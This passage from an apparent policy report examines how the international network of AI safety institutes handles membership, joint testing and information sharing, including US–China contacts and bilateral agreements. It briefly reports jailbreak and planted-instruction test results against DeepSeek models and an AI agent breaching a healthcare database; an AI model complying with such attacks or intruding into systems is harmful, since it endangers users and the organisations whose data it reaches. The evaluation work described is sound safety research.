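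|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation between rivals because they mostly record common knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest several that rivals could draft together, including a common definition of an AI incident, criteria for judging developers' safety plans and standards for protecting model weights from theft. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes write standards to favour their own industries.

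Verification does nearly as well. In principle, the two sides can agree beforehand what to check and check nothing else. The paper's model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Keeping to the agreed checks is harder in practice, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see how its owners guard it. A partner might also build a flaw into the verification method so that it could later pretend to comply. The paper's remedy is to develop such methods in the open and pay outsiders to find the flaws.

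Joint evaluations are harder, mainly because of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. Telling a language model to "think step by step" once made it much better at many tasks. An institute that shares a trick like this to improve a test also shares a way to improve a model. A precise measure of a dangerous capability can also guide somebody who wants to build it. Tests for chemical, biological or cyber risks draw on knowledge that governments already guard. A joint test may also require giving a partner access to the model and the testing system. The partner could tamper with either, though this would be unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

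These differences are smaller than the division into easier and harder areas suggests. No area scores worse than moderate, and the ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The good scores for verification and protocols also assume that the two sides avoid the sensitive parts, and evaluations have harmless parts too. The authors' example is testing whether a model produces false or biased content, and they think that general testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect carries little risk. They say explicitly that rivals needn't avoid the harder areas. The paper also leaves aside the benefits of cooperation, which matters since protocols may be safe partly because they change little.

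By these ratings, the Network's joint testing exercises are harder to open to a rival than most of its recent guidance, which counts as protocols. A Chinese body could help write such documents without access to anyone's model.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US institute has tested Chinese models without China's cooperation, because it can download them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. The American models did better on most tests, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by a third party.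 CAISI later published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

Some developers of open models objected that the DeepSeek report conflated the risks of DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, with those of the weights, which people can run on their own machines. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives but had no matching test for American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance and a warning against foreign AI. None of this makes the figures wrong, and the gap in the safeguards test is too large for a small difference in method to explain. But readers in Beijing or Nairobi have an obvious reason to discount the results, because the US government was testing a product that competes with American ones.

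A Chinese evaluation of American models would raise the same doubt. Shared values are supposed to remove that doubt, and where they are missing, verification might. Bucknall and colleagues describe "verifiable audits", whose reported results others can confirm to be accurate, but the methods are still immature. An ordinary joint test, with both sides watching, would also remove some of the doubt.

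### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile helped to set up a larger body of its own. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. The intergovernmental organisation, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, aims to promote international cooperation on AI and global AI governance, so that the technology is "beneficial, safe and fair".

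The reported terms set no condition on a member's political system. They commit the organisation to some values, including the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered approach", but nearly every government has already accepted the first and few would object to the second. Ethiopia's innovation ministry described the country's membership as a sign of commitment to AI, digital transformation and technology cooperation, and made no claim about shared politics.

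This openness lets the organisation speak for a wider range of countries than the Network can. But it also makes a government's signature almost no evidence of how that government would handle a secret or report a bad result. The organisation may never need such evidence, because nothing in the reported agreement commits its members to testing AI models together. For now, it competes with the Network more for diplomatic standing than for technical work.

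### The US–China dialogue

The most direct contact between the American and Chinese governments on AI safety now takes place outside both groups, and it began within trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue during a round of economic talks in the United States in September 2026. The lead negotiators were Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

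Presidents Trump and Xi formalized the arrangement during Xi's state visit later that month. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. The two governments also number the meetings differently. The American side described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

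A channel matters because an AI agent from one country could get into a power grid or a government database in the other, and the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A channel also needs rules, and Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in the same article whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would sit at each end. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) wanted the November round to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. These rules are protocols in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, and they belong to the area that the paper rates safest for rivals.

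Bessent hoped to go further, and said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is close to the Network's work. He did not claim shared values as a basis for this exchange, and he warned against any illusions about the differences between the two countries. The US government thus seems willing to discuss testing methods with a rival that it has shown no wish to have in the Network. These positions are fairly consistent, because in a two-sided dialogue Washington can decide what to share each time, and no third country has to worry about who else is taking part.

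Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Rediff reported. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

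The round of talks between officials was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the 27th for the talks, evidently meaning 27 November, and that their teams were still working out the agenda and participants. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published an outcome, so it is unclear whether the talks took place. The public accounts also mention no role for CAISI or the Chinese association, the two bodies whose staff would know most about testing a model.

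## Technical capacity as a condition

Two governments that agree about AI can still gain nothing from testing together if one of them has no staff who can run a test. Just before the Network's first meeting, CSIS warned that countries closely aligned in values with the members "may lack the technical expertise to meaningfully contribute", and suggested that newcomers show a minimum level of technical ability before they join.

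An institute needs staff, money, computing power, access to models, a safe place to keep secrets, and people who know the languages or dangers that a test covers. Capacity looks easier to judge than values because staff numbers and budgets are easy to check, but a government can be strong in some of these areas and weak in others. Whether it qualifies as a partner may therefore depend on which ones the membership rules include.

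### Money and staff

According to CSIS, most of the institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year in 2024, and the more established ones employed 20 to 30 people, while UK AISI had about £50 million a year. Even budgets can be hard to establish, though. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed Britain's funding as £100 million until 2030, which comes to less than £20 million a year. The CSIS figure, which came from private sources, was closer to those from Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), which put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30.

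In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and the chancellor confirmed it in that month's Budget (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Spread evenly over four years, the money would raise the institute's planned budget by half.

The budget of the American institute, CAISI, has stayed flat by comparison. In 2024 the Biden administration asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work. But CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the 2026 funding deal, Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, the added task of evaluating American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's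 *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million.

Japan's institute is smaller still. A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office lists 31 staff, some of whom also hold other posts, and ¥380 million from a supplementary budget, or about £1.9 million at the document's exchange rate. The same document lists about 200 staff at UK AISI in September 2025, including 90 experts, with a target of 300.

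| Member | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 200 (2025) | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27, plus £120 million announced in 2026 |
| United States | Perhaps 60 (2026) | $10 million a year (fiscal 2024 to 2026) |
| Japan | 31, including shared posts | ¥380 million (supplementary budget for fiscal 2024) |
| European Union | About 50 expected in the safety unit (2024) | €46.5 million to set up the whole AI Office |
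| Canada | — | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | — | $37 million to set up the parent centre (2022) |

The American staff figure is inferred from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which says UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The official budgets suggest a funding ratio nearer eight. The amounts for the EU, Canada and Singapore date from 2024 or earlier. Australia, Kenya and South Korea are missing because Araujo and colleagues did not count them among the seven jurisdictions that then had something like an institute.

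An institute's headcount is a poor guide to its skill. Transformer describes CAISI as small but having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Such people are hard to hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. An institute of thirty can therefore lose much of its ability when a few people leave. It can also lose people for political reasons, as in April 2026, when the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days.

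### Computing power, access and secrets

The computing power an institute can afford affects its test results. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheaper tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network after ten attempts might succeed after a thousand. Because more attempts cost more money, an institute with a small budget could test a dangerous model honestly and competently and still report that it was harmless.

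The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. Few other members are likely to have anything similar. A membership rule could address this gap by requiring institutes to report how much computing each test used, so that partners know how far to rely on a reassuring result.

Access to models is harder to interpret. DSIT reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, which is good evidence that developers are willing to work with it. But they may have reasons other than its skill. Adan and colleagues thought that companies shared information with the British and American governments largely because the companies were based in those countries and therefore open to government pressure. An equally skilled team in Canberra would have less bargaining power. It would also get less practice on unreleased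 models, which would make it harder to build the record that might persuade a developer to give it access.

Secure data handling may be the most important part of capacity for sensitive work and the hardest to verify. An outsider can ask whether an institute vets its staff, isolates its test machines and limits who sees hazardous results. Good answers are reassuring, but the real test is an attempted theft, which the institute may not notice or may not want to disclose.

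Knowledge of a language or a local danger is much easier to demonstrate. A team that understands how people write about explosives in Swahili, or how fraudsters address elderly customers in Korean, can write test questions for others to examine. Writing these questions costs far less than a supercomputer, and some of the best-funded institutes will have little of the knowledge required.

### How far the institutes differ

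Araujo and colleagues tried to define what an AI safety institute was in 2024. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI, had no power to regulate and put evaluations at the centre of their work. Their other main jobs were research, standards and cooperation.

Even these three did rather different things. Only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations, while the American one had detailed plans and around a dozen staff. Japan's had announced that it would not do its own research and development, and planned instead to use tests built by others, examine methods and write guidance. A rule that admitted only institutes that had tested models themselves might therefore have excluded Japan, even though its institute is one of the three that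 define the type in the study.

The others fit less well. The EU's AI Office both evaluates models and regulates AI across the Union, so it may penalise a developer for a problem the developer showed it. France gave more weight to innovation alongside safety. Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU and Canada, like Japan, to rely on Britain and the United States for the most advanced evaluation work.

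Much of this may have changed since 2024, but the study still shows why measuring capacity on a single scale would be misleading. Legal power is one kind of capacity, and the EU has more of it than the first-wave institutes. Japan's institute has few staff, but Japan's Cabinet Office says it leads the Network's joint testing work. Organising a test that ten members can run in the same way also takes skill, which budget figures don't measure.

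Technical capacity does not guarantee influence or visible results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI, and Anthropic did the same for its Mythos and Fable models. UK AISI's greater funding and staff probably help explain the difference. But in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so CAISI's public record probably understates what its staff can do.

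### The case for a minimum

CSIS thought the Network should be open to more countries, partly because developing countries might notice risks that existing members and their companies had missed. But it worried that the few available experts would do less testing if they had to explain the basics to new members who could not contribute. It therefore suggested that applicants demonstrate "a minimum degree of expertise and capacity" before joining. Countries that fell short could work with the Network through partnerships with the OECD, the G20 or the Global Partnership on AI.

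CSIS didn't say where the minimum should be. It also wanted members' influence in the Network to grow with the money, time and expertise they contributed, and expected the American and British institutes to lead as a result. That would reward contributions, but countries with small budgets would find it hard to catch up. Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments test AI, funded the paper, but the argument about unskilled members is reasonable regardless.

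The argument for requiring technical capacity is stronger for joint tests than for guidance documents. In a joint test, one careless team can spoil the comparison, so every participant needs some skill. When members write guidance together, an inexperienced one does little harm if its officials mostly read drafts and ask questions, and their confusion may even show where the guidance is unclear.

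CSIS also suggested that Kenya and Australia, founding members that had no institutes, could contribute in "more specialized ways" while the mature institutes took on more responsibility. This weakens the case for its own threshold, because if a founder can do useful work without general capacity, a newcomer might as well. A minimum that applied only to later members would be hard to justify.

### Core, associate and observer members

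The classes of membership that Adan and colleagues proposed, in a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, would also avoid an all-or-nothing decision about a country's capacity. The Financial Action Task Force (an international body against money laundering) and the International Organization for Standardization already have tiers of this kind. The Network would have three:

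| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Full vote, leadership of working groups, access to all shared resources | Take part in all activities, lead working groups and help to run the Network |
| Associate | Countries with some focus on AI safety, but whose government work is at an early stage | A place in working groups, access to selected resources, presence without a vote when members make decisions | Contribute actively to working groups and share relevant information |
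| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | A place in particular groups or projects, access to selected resources | Give expert advice, take part in projects and support public engagement |

The proposal is stricter than the table suggests. Core members should have a well-resourced institute and strong cybersecurity, because they can see everything the Network shares. Their access would still be narrower than "all shared resources" implies, because the proposal advises against giving the Network as a whole access to unreleased models. Even some core members might not be able to keep such information safe.

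Adan and her colleagues also proposed a small secretariat, with permanent places for the most developed institutes (probably the British and American ones) and temporary places for one to three other core members. This would create a higher tier within the core, so a mid-sized institute could have a full vote but little say over the agenda.

A more serious problem is that the associate tier would combine two very different kinds of government. Some would be beginners. Others would have plenty of expertise, but the core members would not want to work closely with them because of weak cybersecurity or political rivalry. The paper suggests China might belong in this second group. An outsider who saw a country on the list of associates could not tell whether it lacked expertise or the other members distrusted it, so a combined tier would make membership a worse guide to trustworthiness.

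### Three governments in the tiers

The first of three hypothetical applicants founded its institute by decree last year. The institute has twelve staff, most of them on loan from other ministries. It has published a sensible guide for businesses but has never tested a model. It is "established" in the sense that it legally exists, which would make the country a core member. Whether it is "well-resourced" is unclear, because the proposal sets no figure and doesn't say which job the resources must be enough for. Twelve people may be plenty for writing guidance but far too few for testing whether an agent can break into a power grid.

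The second applicant has a strong institute with sixty researchers and a large computer, but hackers have twice stolen data from other parts of its government. It easily meets the institutional test for core membership but might fail the cybersecurity test. The members would have to decide whether the thefts reflected badly on the institute, which may have much better protection than the agencies that were hacked. The proposal includes no agreed security standard and no inspector, so although the condition is meant to be technical, the members would probably make a political decision based on how much they already trusted the government.

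The third country has no institute, but a university in its capital has an excellent team that writes safety tests in four languages spoken by 80 million people. The university could become an observer and join a project on testing in those languages, where it might know more than any other participant, but only core members lead working groups. If the government then hired two officials to think about AI safety, even with no technical training, the country could perhaps claim "some focus" on the subject and move up to associate, a higher status than the university team's work had earned it.

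These odd results don't make tiers a bad idea, since any written rule will produce a few. The tiers were also meant to leave the members some flexibility. But the members would need to judge all three applicants case by case, and to publish their reasons if the tiers were to be useful to outsiders.

### What a threshold can miss

A general minimum for technical capacity would tend to exclude the countries whose languages and uses most need testing. Developers do much of their safety work in English, and when the Network tested models in several languages, safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. A country where people ask a chatbot for medical advice in a language few engineers speak may be exposed to failures that no well-funded institute is looking for, and it is likely to be too poor for a large institute of its own. If the minimum is based on skill at testing the usual risks in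 English, it will exclude the people best placed to find those failures.

Governments can also meet a threshold without having the capacity to test models. If the rule requires an institute, a minister can announce one, rename an existing office and appoint a director. This needn't be dishonest, since new institutes take time to build, and India is still setting up the one it announced in 2025. But if an announcement is enough to qualify, governments have little reason to pay for technical capacity.

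It would be better to ask applicants to run a trial test. The members could choose a model whose weights anyone can download, so that the applicant would need no permission from a developer. They would give the applicant an agreed method, compare its results with their own, and require it to show its transcripts, settings and computing costs. This would exclude large but inactive institutes without ruling out small teams. The trial could be in the applicant's own language, which would give the existing members something in return. It would reveal very little about whether the applicant handles data securely, so the members would have to check that separately before sharing anything sensitive.

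A capacity condition protects the Network mainly against incompetent partners who would waste its members' time. It can't establish what a government intends to do, so members still have to judge motives separately. That judgement may matter most for governments that pass easily, because a capable but hostile partner can do real damage with what it learns.

### Helping members to become capable

Some countries may have to join before they become capable, although the case for a threshold assumes the opposite order. Japan was a founding member with an institute of about thirty people. A draft of its national AI plan called for doubling the staff immediately, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister has since spoken of expanding it to around 200, close to the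 size of UK AISI. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a revised plan to expand the institute's capabilities through closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. It is too early to say whether the institute will grow as planned. But the government evidently expects foreign partners to help build its capacity, and would have been worse off if they had required that capacity before admitting Japan.

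Working groups are a cheap way to give other countries the same chance. Adan and colleagues suggested that some groups be open to observers who wanted to build expertise, and that a joint fund pay for members who couldn't afford to take part. Contributions might eventually depend on the size of each country's economy. CSIS thought researcher exchanges would be among the less expensive forms of cooperation. A six-month placement at a working institute would probably teach a new evaluator more than several conferences, though the host would have to keep the visitor away from models that developers had shared in confidence.

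Training takes staff away from testing, a drawback its supporters tend to play down. The few people who can teach elicitation are also needed to test the next model. UK AISI, with 90 experts, can probably spare some, but an institute with ten would have to cancel tests.

### Regional institutes

The regional institutes that Adan and colleagues mentioned would let countries pool their capacity. Ten small countries that could each afford three evaluators might together employ thirty, buy computing time in bulk and divide the languages to be tested among themselves.

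The EU's AI Office is the closest example, but the EU has advantages that other regions lack. A single AI law applies throughout the Union, and a permanent civil service can hire staff and sign contracts for the whole bloc.

Southeast Asia is trying a looser arrangement. In 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship, the governments of ASEAN, the region's main political association, agreed to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the international Network, so Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines have no seat there, despite their combined population of several hundred million. A regional network could let their researchers contribute without each government first having to build a large institute.

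The regional body could not easily take on the AI Office's role. ASEAN generally decides by consensus and has no regulator with authority over its members' AI markets. If the body asked for a seat in the international Network, somebody would have to decide who voted on its behalf and whether Singapore kept its own seat. Protecting secrets would be harder still, because developers and existing members would worry about the least secure government with access to the shared files, even if the regional body itself was careful.

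These difficulties matter much less for work that involves no secrets. Singapore's institute could teach the Network's methods to its neighbours, who could write and check tests in Thai, Vietnamese or Indonesian for the other members to run. The neighbours wouldn't need to join the Network or have access to an unreleased model.

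## What members share, and with whom

A member government can send people to the Network's meetings and help write its guidance. Membership does not entitle it to access unreleased models or other members' confidential results, because whoever holds the models or results decides separately who may see them.

Members therefore share sensitive material mostly outside the Network. As a group, the ten members exchange methods and draft guidance. Pairs of governments also sign agreements that let their institutes swap staff, research and sometimes test results. Each institute also makes voluntary arrangements with the developers that own the models. A government may take part in one of these channels but not another. Kenya, for example, has a seat in the Network but no known agreement with another government or a developer. Germany has no seat of its own, but it has an agreement with Britain.

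### Sorting information by risk

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a method for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the whole Network. It focuses on these two because they have most of what the other members would like to see. Both work in countries with frontier developers, and the British institute also produces a lot of research and testing methods.

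Thurnherr thinks sharing would benefit the British and American institutes. If all the members expect similar things of developers, British and American companies face fewer conflicting demands, and no company gains much by moving to the country with the weakest standards. Sharing may also reassure governments that depend on the two institutes to notice a danger. Partners who know what the two institutes have already tried can also take on some of the work.

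The method starts with a piece of information that seems useful to share. The institute then asks two questions about it:

- Does it include sensitive or proprietary material, such as a company's trade secrets?
- If it leaked, could it help somebody build more capable AI, or increase a risk to national security?

Each answer can be no, unclear or yes, and the two answers together put the information into one of three classes:

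| Answers | Thurnherr's name for the class | What the institute should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to both | "No brainers" | Share with the whole Network by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| At least one unclear, neither yes | "Gray area" | Decide case by case, according to domestic priorities | Early research results, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed testing methods, test results once the model is on the market |
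| Yes to at least one | "High trust" | Keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share with particular allies | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

If the answer to any of the questions is yes, the institute does not share the information with the Network, however much other members would benefit. It considers benefits only at the start, when deciding whether the information is worth sharing. This makes the method quick and cautious, but it treats an urgent warning the same as a routine score if both contain a trade secret.

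### A definition of an AI incident

Suppose UK AISI has drafted a definition of an AI incident. The draft sets out how much financial or physical damage an incident must involve, and what it means for an AI system to have "caused" that damage.

The draft definition contains nothing that belongs to a developer. Anyone who stole it would learn the reporting threshold, but nothing about how to build a stronger model or attack a power station. UK AISI should therefore share the draft with all ten members.

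Members could benefit from a shared definition of an AI incident. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database in September 2026, a government that counted only physical damage might have recorded no incident, while one that counted stolen data would have recorded a serious one. Thurnherr expects shared definitions to prevent such misunderstandings and to make an international reporting system easier to set up. Members can also agree on a definition without promising to report anything, which probably makes agreement easier.

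The answers would change if the draft's main example were a real, unpublished break-in at a developer. A detailed account could show other attackers where the company was vulnerable, and Thurnherr would keep it from the Network. UK AISI could remove the example and send the rest.

### A test result before release

Suppose UK AISI finishes testing a model three weeks before its launch and finds that the model can break into a simulated company network if it gets enough attempts.

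This time the answer to the first question is yes, because competitors would like to know what an unannounced product can do. The answer to the second is probably also yes, because a hostile government could learn how far ahead the developer was, and a criminal could learn which kinds of attack were worth trying. So Thurnherr would keep the result from the Network, though UK AISI might still show it to a trusted ally.

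Three weeks later the model is on sale and competitors can test it. The result is now less of a commercial secret, so Thurnherr moves it to the case-by-case class. The risk of sharing it then depends largely on the level of detail. A sentence saying that the model completed a third of the tasks is fairly harmless, while full transcripts might show an attacker how to get the same performance. The developer may still resent an institute that shares an embarrassing result without asking.

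Thurnherr accepts that such broad categories need to be split up. In this example, UK AISI could send the score to all members and the transcripts to only one or two. The Canadian institute addresses a related question in a paper on what evaluators should publish.

Waiting means that most members learn about the danger at the same time as everybody else. A hospital in Nairobi or Seoul might have used those three weeks to repair its systems. Thurnherr suggests that less detailed reports of cyber incidents could go to the Network, and a short warning about a model might work the same way. But even a short warning would reveal that a powerful model was coming, so the developer might object to that too.

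### The costs of sharing and of keeping quiet

The more institutes hold a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each institute independently had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking a particular file in a year, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with two institutes holding the file and about 18% with ten. Real institutes differ in security, so the least secure member would probably account for much of the risk.

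An institute that shares information can also lose the cooperation of developers. A company that volunteers its secrets to an institute can stop if they reach too many people. Thurnherr points out that an institute without legal powers may then be unable to get the information, and may not even know what to ask for. It would also find it harder to work with the company on standards. The EU's AI Office has regulatory powers, so it should depend less on goodwill than the British or American institute.

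Secrecy also has drawbacks, mainly duplicated work. Two institutes that don't share early results can spend months on the same failed approach. But Thurnherr thinks some duplication is healthy in a young field, and warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes share too much. If all ten members adopted a cyber test that gave models too few attempts, they could all conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. Their matching results would look like strong confirmation, even though they all came from one mistake that an institute with its own test might have caught.

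Shared plans can be hard to abandon because partners may have built their own work on them. Sharing also takes time, since somebody has to find the right documents, check them for secrets and send them.

Thurnherr mentions monoculture, lock-in and staff time but leaves them out of the two questions, so an item can pass both and still cause problems if everyone copies it. Testing software, for example, is one of the "no brainers", yet a fault in a widely used program could distort results in every institute that ran it. Members could limit the damage by sharing the software but writing some of their own tests.

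The method also reflects a British and American point of view. A risk to London's relations with a developer counts against sharing, but none of the method's questions covers what happens to Kenya or Japan if they learn of a danger too late. A method written for those governments would probably include one. Thurnherr expects the framework to need frequent changes, since members may leave, the two institutes may lose their information advantage, or new laws may force developers to disclose more.

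### Agreements between two governments

Thurnherr allows for sharing with particular allies, and several members have agreements that could support it. Britain signed most of the known agreements, the first of them with France. On 29 February 2024 it announced a partnership between UK AISI and Inria, the French computer science institute, to support "the safe and responsible development of AI technology", according to the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association*. France had no AI safety institute at the time, so UK AISI worked with a research body.

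The agreement between Britain and the United States followed on 1 April 2024 and was more ambitious. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intentions that is usually not legally binding. The two institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, work together on research and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws and contracts.

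The reference to contracts matters because institutes may promise developers confidentiality. If a developer's contract with the British institute forbids the institute to show a model to anyone else, the memorandum doesn't override it. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists "model access" among the things the two institutes had agreed to share, but the government's summary leaves it out. In practice, they could presumably share access only when the developer agreed.

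Britain and Canada announced a partnership on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), they would arrange secondments and share computing power. UK AISI also offered the Canadian institute part of its priority allocation on the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facility, for joint research, a fairly generous offer to an institute that was still being set up. The two governments said they would work towards a fuller memorandum.

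Australia and Canada published their *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) in March 2026. It shows how little such a document can commit a government to. The two countries may exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations, conduct joint research and exchange staff. They have 180 days to write a workplan. But the memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations, provides no money and keeps disputes out of court. Either country can end it with six months' notice.

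It also doesn't authorise the two governments to share information that carries a security classification. They expect each other to keep other material about their joint work confidential, but a government that wants to disclose something only has to "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the other, and doesn't need its permission. A developer would be unwise to let the governments share its secrets on those terms. The governments can make separate arrangements with stricter conditions, and would probably have to for anything valuable.

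Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists their aims as sharing information on new capabilities and risks, comparing ways of testing and doing joint research. They also promise to support the Network's work, so they evidently see the memorandum and the Network as complementary. In the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*, ministers presented the partnership as a way to keep up with frontier AI, including its possible misuse.

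The Australian institute was still being set up when the two governments signed the agreement, so it can't have earned the partnership through its testing record. ITPro reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, welcomed the agreement by calling Australia a trusted partner, and that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, spoke of "strengthening cooperation with democracies". The agreement is better evidence of long-standing trust between the two governments than of anything the new institute had done.

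Britain and Germany have also agreed to work together on research, testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Germany was planning its own national AI safety body at the time. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called the two countries "natural partners". A government evidently doesn't need its own seat in the Network before it can work with UK AISI.

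Four of the Network's members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) also belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance whose fifth member is New Zealand. Britain's agreements with the other three, and Australia's with Canada, are all between alliance members, which suggests that governments found it easiest to start with countries they already trusted with secrets. But the Australian–Canadian memorandum excludes classified material, so the two countries' institutes don't automatically get what their intelligence agencies exchange.

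### What developers grant to each institute

No agreement between governments can give an institute access to a model that neither of them has. For that, an institute needs the developer.

The US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These set out how it would receive major new models before and after their release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. At the time, the institute also planned to work with its British partner to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported.

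British arrangements have been more varied. In February 2025 Anthropic signed a memorandum with Britain's science ministry, DSIT, but its subject, as its title indicates, was AI opportunities (*Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, 2025). UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* separately describes the institute's continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The institute's specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' models and help strengthen their safeguards.

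In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to exchange technical information on what those models can do and on signs that AI progress is speeding up. But the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and not legally binding, and it lasts for 36 months. It doesn't define "priority" or make clear whether access must come before release.

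Such agreements show that a developer was willing to work with an institute when it signed, but not how long testers get with a model or whether they get a version without safeguards. The company can also change its mind, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

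### The joint tests of 2024

For a few months in 2024, the British and American institutes came close to the kind of sharing that Thurnherr would reserve for trusted allies. In the first known step, in June, UK AISI tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The US institute had not yet announced an agreement with Anthropic, so it might not otherwise have had this information. Anthropic did not say that UK AISI had deep access to the model, so the post suggests that the access was probably shallow.

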